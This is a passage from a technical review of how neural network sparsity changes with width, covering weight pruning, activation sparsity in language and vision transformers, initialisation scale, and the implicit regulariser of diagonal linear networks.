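Three years before Schoots and colleagues, Casper and colleagues asked a similar question about neurons and seemed to reach the opposite answer, that wider networks "are not really that wide". They varied the width from a quarter of the default to four times the default, and counted how many neurons were prunable (the network could tolerate losing them at random) or redundant (their activity could be calculated from that of other neurons).

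Casper and colleagues summarize their results with the gain, the average factor by which the number of dispensable neurons grows when the width doubles. With a gain of 2, dispensable neurons keep the same share of the network, and with a larger gain their share rises. For untrained networks, they derive an expected gain of exactly 2 on both measures, because neurons with random weights contribute equally on average. The baseline for weights is also strictly proportional growth.

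| Networks and data | Gain in prunable neurons | Gain in redundant neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset | 3.15 to 3.86 | 1.79 to 2.20 |
| AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, with true or random labels | 1.97 to 2.69 | 2.21 to 2.59 |
| AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with or without regularisation | 2.70 to 2.93 | 2.17 to 2.39 |
| Networks with one inner layer, on artificial data | 2.03 to 2.14 | 2.08 to 2.45 |

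Doubling the width therefore usually more than doubles the number of dispensable neurons. The exceptions are redundant neurons in Inception-v3 and prunable neurons in ResNet56 trained on random labels. Weight decay, dropout (switching off random neurons during training) and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) had only modest effects on these trends. In Inception-v3, widening a single layer added dispensable neurons to that layer but not to the others.

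Training on random labels tests whether the trend depends on finding a real pattern in the data, because a network can only memorise such labels. Networks of at least the default width memorised the labels of 99% or more of the training images, and their number of redundant neurons still more than doubled with each doubling of width. A growing share of redundant neurons therefore does not indicate that a network will perform well on new images.

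Casper and colleagues also report that the number of neurons a network needs grew with width in every network they tested, though usually by less than a factor of two.

### Shares and absolute numbers

The two papers agree, because the share of dispensable neurons can rise while the number of needed neurons also rises. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, of which 10 are dispensable. If doubling the width triples the number of dispensable neurons (a gain of 3), the wider layer has 30 dispensable neurons out of 200. The dispensable share has risen from 10% to 15%, but the number of needed neurons has also risen from 90 to 170, an increase four times as large as the increase in dispensable neurons.

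The fully connected network of Schoots and colleagues follows the same pattern when its width doubles from the default:

| | Default width | Twice the default | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 266,200 | 592,400 | 2.23-fold |
| Core | 115,300 | 231,000 | 2.00-fold |
| Removable weights | 150,900 | 361,400 | 2.39-fold |

Removable weights grow faster than the network, as dispensable neurons usually do in the experiments of Casper and colleagues. The core grows more slowly than the network, but it still doubles. Over the full range of widths, removable weights grow about 186-fold and the core about 37-fold. Whether this counts as a bias towards sparsity or density depends on the baseline. The wider network is sparser than it would be if the core grew in proportion to the network, but much denser than the null hypothesis predicts.

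*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar split in the activity of language models. In a model with 130 million weights, a measure that includes weakly used directions grew almost in proportion to width, with an exponent of about 1.07. A measure of the dominant directions grew more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.60.

The agreement does not extend to ResNets. Schoots and colleagues found that the density of their ResNet hardly changed with width, while Casper and colleagues found that the share of prunable neurons in theirs usually rose. The pruning methods differ in too many ways to identify the reason, and Casper and colleagues also trained their ResNets with weight decay.

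The number of needed neurons doesn't have to grow as a network widens, but it can grow without changing the network's answers. Casper and colleagues give an artificial example in which each input is a list of zeros and ones. The correct label always equals both the first entry and the parity of the remaining N entries, meaning whether they contain an odd number of ones. One inner neuron is enough to copy the first entry, while computing the parity can take 2^N neurons, each detecting one combination. With ten remaining entries, a layer of 1,024 neurons could therefore label the data perfectly with one neuron in use or with all of them. Both solutions fit the data equally well, so only an inductive bias could make training favor one over the other.

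### How much the task itself needs

Digit recognition takes far fewer weights than the cores in the table above contain. Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Backpropagation*, trained networks on MNIST without gradients. The method makes a random change to a weight and keeps the change unless the loss rises. In one experiment, Zhao prioritized changes that set weights to zero but also made other random changes. A network with 334,336 weights ended up with about 1,097 nonzero weights, and its accuracy stayed above 95.5%.

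This network has one more inner layer than the one Schoots and colleagues used, and a step that rescales each layer's activity, so its solution can't simply be copied into theirs. Without the rescaling step, about 4% of the weights (roughly 13,000) remained, with a test accuracy of 97.83%. With or without that step, the remaining weights number fewer than those in the core of Schoots and colleagues' narrowest network, and are a tiny fraction of the 622,000 in the core of their widest. Zhao deliberately searched for zeros, so the result shows that small solutions exist, but not that ordinary training tends to find them.

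Zhao also trained networks only by deleting weights from a random start. After 500 rounds, about a third of the weights remained in a network with inner layers of 256 neurons, half at a width of 512, and two thirds at 1,024. The wider networks seemed to have larger cores and higher density, but many of their remaining weights may not have been tested enough. Each network had the same 5 million deletion attempts, which is about 15 per weight in the narrowest network and fewer than 2 in the widest.

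How many neurons a network can lose depends on the difficulty of the task. In *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, Kumar (2025) made five tasks from MNIST, each to tell two digits apart, and used networks with a single hidden layer of 2 to 64 neurons. Four neurons were enough for 0 and 1. Stable training took about 10 neurons for 1 and 7 and for 5 and 6, and between 12 and 24 for 4 and 9.

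Kumar then pruned the trained networks by magnitude, without retraining. On 0 and 1, most showed no discernible drop in score even with 99% of their weights removed. On 4 and 9, the drop was still small, around 0.01 on a score where 1 is perfect. Larger drops were rare and mostly affected networks barely big enough for their task. On some harder tasks, moderate or heavy pruning raised the score slightly.

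This is much more pruning than Schoots and colleagues' networks tolerated, but we can't attribute the difference to task difficulty alone, because Kumar's networks also had one inner layer instead of two and trained with a learning rate 30 times as high. The comparison between digit pairs within Kumar's experiments is better evidence, since the training procedure was the same.

Kumar's results don't show whether the core grows with width. Pruning stopped after removing 99% of the weights, which leaves about 30 in a network with 4 inner neurons and about 500 in one with 64. If both networks still work, their cores could be the same size or differ by a factor of 16. Testing the null hypothesis on such an easy task would require pruning until the networks failed.

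In three networks that Kumar examined more closely, every inner neuron was active on at least some images, both before and after pruning removed 95% of the weights. Kumar concludes that the sparsity is in the weights rather than the neurons. But the network for 4 and 9 still had an average of about 39 weights per neuron after pruning, so it isn't surprising that all 24 neurons remained active. A neuron can also be active without being necessary to the network.

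The extra neurons may have been useful in a way that accuracy on clean images doesn't measure, so this accuracy could understate how much of a wide network is in use. When Kumar covered a random 7 × 7 patch of each image of a 4 or 9, the network with 64 neurons scored 0.862 and the one with 24 scored 0.847.

### Why a wider layer can lose a larger share

El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025) prove in *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* that sufficiently wide networks of certain shapes contain sparse subnetworks that give nearly the same outputs. Their method goes through a layer's weights, starting with those that would affect the loss least if changed. It either keeps a weight, with probability p, and divides it by p so that its average value stays the same, or sets it to zero.

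A simple case illustrates why width helps. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs, all equal to 1, and each has a weight of 1/n. Its output is 1. After this kind of random pruning the output is still 1 on average, with a typical error of

√((1 − p) / (pn))

If p is 0.3, the error is about 0.15 for 100 inputs but only 0.015 for 10,000. For a typical error of 0.1, the neuron has to keep about 50 of 100 weights or about 99 of 10,000, and never more than 100 however many inputs it has. Similarly, the precision of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country.

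In this example, the number of weights needed levels off as the null hypothesis predicts, but only because the surviving weights become larger. If 99 of the 10,000 weights survive at their original values, the output falls from 1 to about 0.01. A classifier could tolerate this if all its outputs shrank equally, because it chooses the largest. Uneven shrinkage would change its answers. Schoots and colleagues did not rescale the surviving weights, so a network that spreads its computation over many interchangeable weights can have a large core by their measure.

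El Cheairi and colleagues also tested their method on small networks for predicting house prices and classifying digits. They widened one inner layer, kept the next at 40 neurons, and left about 37% of the weights in whichever layer they pruned. As the width grew, the pruned network's outputs moved closer to the original's and its performance improved. This suggests that a wider network could lose a larger share of its weights for the same error, which fits the falling densities in the fully connected network. But because the share was fixed, the number of remaining weights grew with width, so the experiment doesn't test whether a core of constant size would have been enough.

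The theorem also guarantees heavy pruning only when a layer has many more inputs than outputs, or when a large layer is followed by a much smaller one. In the fully connected network of Schoots and colleagues, the first inner layer stays three times as large as the second as both widen. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the necessary share of the weights between the input and the first inner layer to keep falling, and these weights make up most of the network at every width.

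## Repeating the test on activations and on language models

The width experiments counted weights, or neurons that could be permanently removed from a network. Activation sparsity instead depends on how many neurons are active on a given input. The two counts can change separately as a network grows, because a neuron that is inactive on most inputs may still matter on a few.

### Scoring activation sparsity and class selectivity

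In a ReLU network, one can simply count the nonzero outputs. Some other functions almost never output exactly zero, so researchers need a graded score. For a layer of N neurons whose outputs c are never negative, Hoyer sparsity is

H = (√N − Σc / √Σc²) / (√N − 1)

The score is 1 if a single neuron is active and 0 if all neurons are equally active. Four neurons give these values:

| Outputs | Σc | √Σc² | Hoyer sparsity |
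|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The score mostly reflects the share of neurons that are active, so it can rise even as the number of active neurons grows. It is 0.57 when 16 of 64 neurons are equally active, and 0.66 when 100 of 768 are.

Class selectivity describes one neuron across many inputs:

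S = (u_max − u_rest) / (u_max + u_rest)

Here u_max is the neuron's average output on the class it responds to most, and u_rest is its average over the other classes. A neuron in a digit classifier that averages 0.8 on 3s and 0.2 on every other digit has a selectivity of 0.6. A neuron that averages 0.8 on both 3s and 8s, and 0 on the other eight digits, has a selectivity of 0.8, because the 8s are only one of the nine classes averaged in u_rest. High selectivity therefore doesn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic.

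### Width and optimiser in a small digit network

In *Representation learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules*, Park (2022) applied both scores to networks with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. The neurons used the sigmoid function, so their outputs lay between 0 and 1. Park varied the width from 64 to 768 neurons and trained with SGD and three adaptive optimisers.

Sparsity tended to rise with width under all of them. The formula for the Hoyer score doesn't produce this rise by itself, because a layer with the same mix of strong and weak outputs would score about 9% lower at 768 neurons than at 64. Selectivity usually rose too, but it fell when SGD updated the weights after every image. Park suggests that extra neurons let each one specialise more, but has no explanation for the exception.

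At a width of 256, with an update after every 50 images, the optimisers gave quite different results:

| Optimiser | Test accuracy | Hoyer sparsity | Class selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 97.7% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Adam | 98.1% | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Adadelta | 98.2% | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Adagrad | 98.1% | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The accuracies are nearly the same, so the training procedure affected which of several similarly good solutions the network reached. But the update rule is not the only cause. With an update after every image, SGD matched or beat the other optimisers on both scores.

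"Active" is also hard to define for sigmoid neurons. A neuron whose weighted sum is always zero outputs 0.5 on every image, so it counts as active even though its output gives the next layer no information about the image.

### Few neurons fire on each token

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and images into patches. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its feed-forward layers process each token separately. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, counted active neurons in the feed-forward layers of T5, a language model, and ViT, an image classifier. Both models used ReLU neurons. ViT normally uses a smooth activation function, but switching it to ReLU made exact zeros easy to count and lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

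Before training, about half the neurons were active on each token, as expected if random sums are positive half the time. After training, an average of 2.7% were active in the base-sized T5, or about 83 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer. Its densest layer had 12.0% active and its sparsest 1.1%. In the base-sized ViT, the average was 6.3%. Training did not include a penalty for activity. This sparsity arises during training, unlike tolerance to magnitude pruning, which random networks also have.

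The few active neurons varied from token to token. Li and colleagues tracked one T5 layer over 409,600 tokens and found that every neuron was active on some of them, though 93.5% were active on fewer than a tenth.

They then trained T5 models that differed only in the width of the feed-forward layers. Wider models had more active neurons, but these made up a smaller percentage of the total. Deeper models also had a smaller percentage of active neurons. In a 32-layer model, many of the middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active, while no layer in the shallower models fell below 1%.

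One possible explanation is that real data have a simple structure, which a few neurons can capture for each input. To test this, Li and colleagues took the structure away from ViT's training data in three ways:

| Training data | Active neurons after training |
|---|---|
| Real images, every label random | Below 10% in every layer |
| Random pixels in place of images | Below 10% in every layer |
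| Random images and labels, never repeated | Sparser early layers, but about 10% to 20% in the middle layers |

Training on data that never repeats also tests whether sparsity requires a network large enough to memorise its training set, since no network could memorise an endless supply. The middle layers became denser, so memorisation may play some part, but their density stayed far below the initial 50%. The researchers suspect that sparsity comes from the early steps of training, when gradient descent tends to push positive activations down.

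### Current models without exact zeros

The counting method no longer works on most language models. According to *Prox* (2026), the most common type of gated feed-forward layer is now SwiGLU, which Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral all use. A SwiGLU neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth function called SiLU, and multiplies the results. For an input of −2, SiLU gives about −0.24, whereas ReLU gives 0. Almost every neuron therefore has a nonzero, though possibly very small, output on every token. *Spark Transformer*, by You, Wu and colleagues, responds to the move away from ReLU by building activation sparsity back into the design.

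*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how many of a model's smallest activations can be set to zero with little loss of accuracy. For each token, the method keeps the largest activations until they make up a fixed share of the layer's total absolute activity, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if six neurons output 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a share of 90% keeps the first three. The critical sparsity is the largest percentage of zeros at which the model retains 99% of its original accuracy, averaged over nine language tasks. The test resembles pruning weights until accuracy falls, except that it removes activations, and the set of silenced neurons changes from token to token.

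In Google's Gemma 3 models, whose names give their size in billions of weights, critical sparsity rises steadily with size. Multiplying the remaining share by the width of a feed-forward layer gives the average number of neurons a layer needs per token:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Critical sparsity, pretrained | Neurons needed | Critical sparsity, instruction-tuned | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
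| 1B | 6,912 | 50.2% | 3,440 | 50.0% | 3,460 |
| 4B | 10,240 | 58.6% | 4,240 | 62.8% | 3,810 |
| 12B | 15,360 | 69.5% | 4,690 | 78.8% | 3,260 |
| 27B | 21,504 | 74.1% | 5,570 | 84.1% | 3,430 |

The largest pretrained model's layers are 3.1 times as wide as the smallest's, but it needs only 1.6 times as many neurons per token. In the instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to follow requests, the number needed hardly changes with model size. These models would nearly satisfy the null hypothesis if it were about active neurons per layer instead of weights. But the larger models also have more layers (62 in the largest and 26 in the smallest), so the total number of active neurons still grows.

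Other families show a weaker pattern. In Llama 3, critical sparsity rises from 44.4% at 1 billion weights to 51.9% at 8 billion, and the number of neurons needed per layer grows from about 4,550 to 6,900. In Qwen2.5, critical sparsity falls from 71.2% at 3 billion weights to 61.0% at 7 billion. The 7-billion model has wider layers but fewer of them, and Szatkowski and colleagues think such uneven scaling may explain part of the fluctuation. Unlike the T5 models, then, these families aren't controlled experiments on width.

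Critical sparsity also varies from task to task, and a more refined way of choosing activations might set more of them to zero. The percentages are therefore most useful for comparing models tested in the same way. They can't be compared directly with T5's 2.7%, which counts every nonzero output, whether or not it is needed.

### One-shot pruning of pretrained models

*The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models* (Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the closest early counterpart for weights to the small-network tests. Jaiswal and colleagues removed the smallest weights of pretrained language and image transformers in one step, then fine-tuned what remained on a task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Across the models, they could remove about 30% to 50% of the weights without a significant drop in performance. Performance fell sharply beyond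 a point that depended on the task.

Larger models were not easier to prune. On RTE, a sentence-reasoning task, the sharp drop came at about 60% pruning for BERT-base, while OPT-1.3B could not be pruned beyond 40%, despite having about ten times as many weights. But the two models differ in more than size, since OPT-125M is about as large as BERT-base and tolerated less pruning on every task. Comparing models within the OPT family avoids this problem. Schoots and colleagues consider the effective densities of the three OPT models, which range from 125 million to 1.3 billion weights, consistent with their own results.

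Fine-tuning can repair some of the damage, so a share of 30% to 50% may overstate how much of the original solution was dispensable. Jaiswal and colleagues skipped fine-tuning in one case, Vicuna-7B, and could still remove a large fraction of the weights.

They also trained BERT-base on between 60% and 100% of the same collection of books, with the same number of steps each time. Models trained on more of the books had more weights near zero and performed better after pruning. A difference between released models that looks like an effect of size may therefore come from the training data.

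Magnitude pruning also works less well on language models than on digit classifiers. In *The Sparsity Whisperer*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) say it sharply degrades large language models, and they instead look for weights that help a neuron distinguish similar inputs. Their methods improve on existing ones for Llama models with 7 to 405 billion weights.

### Whether larger models prune better

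In more recent experiments, larger models mostly lose less accuracy than smaller ones at the same level of pruning. In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (2026), Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues removed between 5% and 70% of the weights of models trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They used magnitude pruning at low levels and, at higher levels, a method that prunes too much and then restores the most useful weights. They briefly fine-tuned the models after each round of pruning.

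Their sweep contains something close to a width experiment. The DeiT image transformers come in three sizes with the same number of layers but different widths:

| Model | Width | Weights | Accuracy unpruned | Accuracy with 50% removed | Accuracy with 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 192 | 5.7 million | 72.2% | 67.7% | 52.6% |
| DeiT-Small | 384 | 22 million | 79.9% | 77.2% | 68.6% |
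| DeiT-Base | 768 | 86 million | 81.8% | 80.1% | 74.9% |

With 70% of the weights removed, the narrowest model loses almost 20 points and the widest about 7, but the core sizes are weaker evidence that width makes a network sparser. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the effective densities are 45%, 40% and 35%, so the cores contain about 2.6, 8.8 and 30 million weights. The core grows almost 12-fold while the whole model grows 15-fold, so β is about 0.91. Because pruning advanced in steps of 5%, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.87 to 0.96.

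This is close to the exponents of the small convolutional networks and far from 0, the value under the null hypothesis. With an exponent of 0, DeiT-Base would have an effective density of about 3%. The comparison is harder to interpret than the one for digit networks, because the wider models are also more accurate and may need some of their extra weights to achieve that accuracy. The pruning method also matters. At 50% sparsity, another image transformer, ViT-B/16, was 81.7% accurate with magnitude pruning alone and 83.4% accurate with the combined method.

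Larger networks do not always lose less from pruning. With 70% of their weights removed, ResNet18, ResNet34 and ResNet50 lost 2.5, 1.8 and 2.0 points respectively. Berlyand and colleagues describe the overall pattern only as a tendency.

Removing whole neurons and attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) gives similar results. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), structured pruning at 50% lowered the average accuracy of the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model from 72.1% to 66.5%, but that of the 4-billion-weight model from 65.4% to 47.6%. In *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic*, Simoncini, Varghese and colleagues (2026) halved the computation of a large vision model by pruning 427 million weights without retraining, and lost only 0.8% in accuracy. But they chose which units to remove with a search that minimised the loss,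 so the result is weak evidence of how widely training had spread the computation across units.

One experiment suggests the opposite. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same data in the same order. The models had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, a task that depends on a small set of attention heads that retrieve the name from earlier in the text. The researchers switched off enough of these heads to reduce the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 0.5 units.

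Other parts of the network made up for the entire loss in the smallest model, but in the largest, 0.38 of the 0.5 units remained lost. Smaller models have other heads that normally lower the right name's score, and these lower it less when the retrieving heads fail. Larger models have less of this suppression to remove. Gupta and colleagues also found the effect when they stored the heads' weights less precisely or pruned heads. The effect concerns a single ability, so it doesn't contradict the average results, but a model that tolerates pruning well on average can still have fragile parts.

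### Sparse activations in a dense network

As a model grows, its activations can become sparser while its weights stay about as dense, because different inputs use different neurons. If a random 2.7% of a layer's neurons fired on each token, more than 99% would have fired at least once within 200 tokens. In practice, some neurons fire more often than others, but every neuron in the T5 layer was active at some point. Deleting a neuron that fires on one token in a hundred harms the model's output only on those tokens, but deleting many such neurons eventually harms its output on most tokens.

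Mixture-of-experts models are an extreme example of this. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 feed-forward blocks in each layer and runs 8 of them on each token. Doubling the number of blocks while still running 8 would halve the share active on each token, but the model could still use each block for some tokens.

Ordinary models seem to move in the same direction without such a design. The number of neurons that instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models need per layer and token stays almost flat as the layers triple in width. The core of the DeiT models grows nearly in proportion to model size, so its share of the network shrinks only somewhat. Although the models and tasks differ, these results make it likely that activations can become much sparser with scale while the weights become only slightly sparser.

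## Testing whether the starting weights set the density

A wide network's core might be large mainly because of its starting weights. The share of these weights that are close to zero is the same at every width. If they stay small and contribute little to the trained network, pruning can remove a similar share of weights from narrow and wide networks. Schoots and colleagues tested this explanation by checking whether the weights that started small also ended small, and by comparing two common formulas for setting the starting weights.

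The share stays the same because width affects only the range of the starting weights, which is usually smaller in a wider layer. If a layer draws its weights evenly from −a to a, 40% of them fall between −0.4a and 0.4a, whatever the value of a.

### Whether small weights stay small

In each layer, Schoots and colleagues marked the smallest 40% of the weights before training and the smallest 40% after it. If training had scrambled the order of the weights completely, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of all weights would belong to both groups by chance. They report these overlaps, in percent, for networks with Glorot starting weights (one of the two formulas):

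| Network and layer | Width 0.1 | Width 0.5 | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, first | 25.5 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Fully connected, second | 22.1 | 12.1 | 9.3 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Fully connected, output | 34.1 | 19.3 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Convolutional (Adam), first convolution | 59.2 | 58.6 | 58.7 | 58.9 | – |
| Convolutional (Adam), second convolution | 58.3 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 58.8 | – |
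| Convolutional (Adam), first fully connected | 47.1 | 48.3 | 45.0 | 40.1 | – |
| Convolutional (Adam), second fully connected | 18.4 | 19.5 | 21.8 | 24.7 | – |
| Convolutional (Adam), output | 28.5 | 28.8 | 29.3 | 33.4 | – |

Schoots and colleagues compare all of these with 16%. Most figures for the wider fully connected networks are below 16%, so they provisionally conclude that the starting weights can't explain the density of those networks. Every figure for the convolutional networks is above 16%, so they conclude that the starting weights may play a role there.

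But the figures near 59% can't be shares of all weights. Two groups that each contain 40% of the weights have at most 40% in common. The preprint and the conference version print the same figures and the same 16% baseline, and neither explains how the overlap was normalised. There are several possibilities, where "small" means among the smallest 40% of the layer:

| What the figure could measure | Level expected by chance | Highest possible value | Convolutions (58% to 60%) | First layer of the widest fully connected network (3.1%) |
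|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights small both times, out of all weights | 16% | 40% | Impossible | Far below chance |
| Weights small both times, out of those small at the start | 40% | 100% | Above chance | Far below chance |
| Weights small both times, out of those small at either time | 25% | 100% | Above chance | Far below chance |
| Weights no longer small, out of those small at the start | 60% | 100% | At chance | 97% stayed small |

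The last reading fits best, although it measures the opposite of an overlap. It puts all the convolutions within two percentage points of chance, and it explains the 3.1% because most weights didn't move much. On the other readings, training would have had to make almost all the small weights large and shrink initially larger weights to take their place, a far more thorough exchange than random scrambling would produce. The last reading also fits the trend with width, because a wide network can reach the same loss with a smaller change to each weight.

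This is an inference from the numbers, and checking the released code would settle it. If it is right, the paper's conclusions have to be reversed. In the widest fully connected network, about 96% of the weights that started small also ended small. In the convolutional networks, training reordered the filters almost completely. The first fully connected layer in these networks holds more than 97% of the stored weights at the default width, and between 52% and 60% of its small weights stayed small, compared with 40% by chance.

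The share of weights that start small doesn't by itself determine the density of the fully connected network. The narrowest and widest versions started with the same share, but pruning could remove only about 29% of the weights in the narrowest, compared with about 68% in the widest. Pruning removed so little from the narrowest even though about three quarters of the small weights in its first layer stayed small. These results don't rule out a role for the starting weights.

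The inferred reading also changes what magnitude pruning measures. If only 3.1% of the small weights left the group, and the changes were random in direction, the average weight changed in size by about 2.5% of the largest starting weight. A weight's final size would then depend mostly on its random starting value and reveal little about whether training used it. Some of the weights in the widest network's core would be ones that happened to start large.

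One test would be to return the small weights to their starting values instead of setting them to zero. If this hurt performance much less than ordinary pruning, the network would depend more on the random part of those weights than on the changes made by training.

### Glorot and He starting weights

The other test compared two standard formulas. Both draw each weight evenly from a range centred on zero, but they set the limits of the range differently:

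Glorot: a = √(6 / (n_in + n_out))

He: b = √(6 / n_in)

Here n_in is the number of neurons (or inputs) that feed into the layer, and n_out is the number of neurons in the layer itself. The He range is always wider, by a factor of √(1 + n_out/n_in). In the first layer of the fully connected network, which receives 784 pixels, this factor grows with width:

| Width | Neurons in the first layer | Glorot limit | He limit | Ratio |
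|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.086 | 0.087 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.074 | 0.087 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.051 | 0.087 | 1.71 |

Schoots and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks with both formulas. Networks with He weights needed fewer passes through the data and ended with a higher effective density, and the gap in density grew with network width. Because the gap was still relatively small, they concluded that the starting weights do not cause the density.

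The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. Both formulas give every layer the same share of weights near zero, since 40% of the weights have magnitudes below 40% of the limit. If that share determined the density, the two formulas should produce similar densities, as they did. A stronger test would change the shape of the distribution, for example by starting half of the weights very close to zero.

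The comparison does vary the scale of the starting weights, though by less than a factor of two in the first layer. Both the density gap and the difference in scale grew with network width. The larger starting weights may therefore have caused the denser solutions, at least in the fully connected network. In a simple model, larger starting weights provably have this effect.

### A network whose solution has a formula

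Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a diagonal linear network. Its hidden units are linear, and each is connected to only one input. Each input xᵢ has two weights, pᵢ and mᵢ, and the output is

β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … , where βᵢ = pᵢ² − mᵢ²

The squares arise because each unit uses the same weight for its incoming and outgoing connections. All the weights start at the same value α, the starting scale, so every coefficient βᵢ starts at zero however large α is. The network can represent only linear functions, but training it differs from ordinary linear regression because each coefficient depends on squared weights. The network is closely related to the example from the first section in which each weight was a product of two numbers.

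Suppose there is a single training example with inputs 1 and 2 and target 2. A perfect fit then requires

β₁ + 2β₂ = 2

The fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) is (0, 1), which uses one coefficient. The fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) is (0.4, 0.8), which uses both. Woodworth and colleagues study gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise, whose end point can be calculated exactly.

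Let r be the output minus the target at a given moment. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the weight itself, so the weights change at the rates

dpᵢ/dt = −c r xᵢ pᵢ and dmᵢ/dt = +c r xᵢ mᵢ

where c is a constant that affects only the speed. A quantity that changes in proportion to its own size grows or shrinks exponentially. At the end of training, the weights are therefore

pᵢ = α e^(νxᵢ/2) and mᵢ = α e^(−νxᵢ/2)

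where ν depends on the total error accumulated during the run and is the same for every input. Squaring and subtracting gives

βᵢ = α² (e^(νxᵢ) − e^(−νxᵢ)) = 2α² sinh(νxᵢ)

The requirement that the network fit the example determines ν. Here it gives α²(sinh ν + 2 sinh 2ν) = 1, with these solutions:

| Starting scale α | ν | β₁, β₂ | Final weights p₁, m₁, p₂, m₂ | Output if only the largest weight remains |
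|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.196 | 0.39, 0.80 | 1.10, 0.91, 1.22, 0.82 | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | 2.28 | 0.10, 0.95 | 0.31, 0.03, 0.98, 0.01 | 1.90 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.01, 0.995 | 0.10, 0.001, 0.998, 0.0001 | 1.99 |

The network ends close to the sparse fit when the starting weights are small and close to the dense fit when they are large. As in the product example, the weight on the larger input grows at twice the rate. When α is 0.01, p₂ has to grow about a hundredfold before the network fits the example, and by then it is much larger than p₁. When α is 1, no weight changes by more than about 22%, so the gap between p₁ and p₂ stays small.

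The last column shows the output after pruning. After the small start, deleting three of the four weights lowers the output only from 2 to 1.99. After the large start, deleting even the smallest weight, m₂, raises the output to 3.35, because m₂ was cancelling part of p₂'s contribution. So in this model, a larger starting scale also makes the solution denser as measured by pruning.

### The implicit regulariser

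Woodworth and colleagues also identified the quantity that training minimises among all the perfect fits. Suppose this is some function Q of the coefficients. At the smallest value of Q on the line β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, the slope of Q in each coefficient has to be proportional to that coefficient's input:

∂Q/∂βᵢ = νxᵢ

This is the usual condition for a minimum under a linear constraint. The formula for βᵢ can be turned round to give νxᵢ = arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²), so the slope has to be arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²). Integrating gives

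Q(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

The slope always rises with βᵢ, so Q has a single minimum among the perfect fits, and training ends there. The same argument works for any number of examples, with a separate ν for each. Q is an implicit regulariser because it is not a term in the loss.

The behaviour of Q at large and small α explains the table. If α is large, every βᵢ/α² is close to zero, where q(z) is about z²/4. Q is then proportional to the sum of squares, which favours the dense fit. If α is very small, q(z) is about |z| (ln |z| − 1), and Q is nearly proportional to the sum of absolute values, which favours the sparse fit.

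These extremes are examples of two kinds of training. In the kernel regime, the network's internal features stay almost fixed, and training mostly changes how the network combines them. For small changes in the weights, a network behaves approximately like

f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀) · (w − w₀)

where w₀ is the list of starting weights and ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. If these responses hardly change during training, the network is effectively a linear model that takes them as its inputs. In the rich regime, the responses change to suit the data. In the diagonal network, the output's response to p₂ is proportional to p₂, so it rises by 22% when α is 1 and about a hundredfold when α is 0.01.

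In ordinary linear regression, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to the starting weights. Woodworth and colleagues show that this doesn't quite hold for the diagonal network. Choosing the closest fit would give the same two extremes, but would approach the sparse one much sooner as α shrinks.

### Why the sparse limit needs tiny weights

For small α, the regulariser is approximately

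Q ≈ ln(1/α²) Σ|βᵢ| + Σ|βᵢ| (ln |βᵢ| − 1)

The first sum is the ℓ1 norm. The second is a correction that does not depend on α, so the ℓ1 norm dominates only as fast as ln(1/α²) grows. For this factor to reach 100, α must be about 2 × 10⁻²².

The example reached a sparse fit at a relatively large α because one input was twice the other. If the inputs are 1 and 1.1 and the target is 1.1, the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm is still (0, 1). But with α at 0.01, training ends at about (0.32, 0.71), and getting β₁ down to 0.01 takes an α of about 10⁻¹¹. The two weights grow at nearly the same rate, so they separate only after growing by many orders of magnitude.

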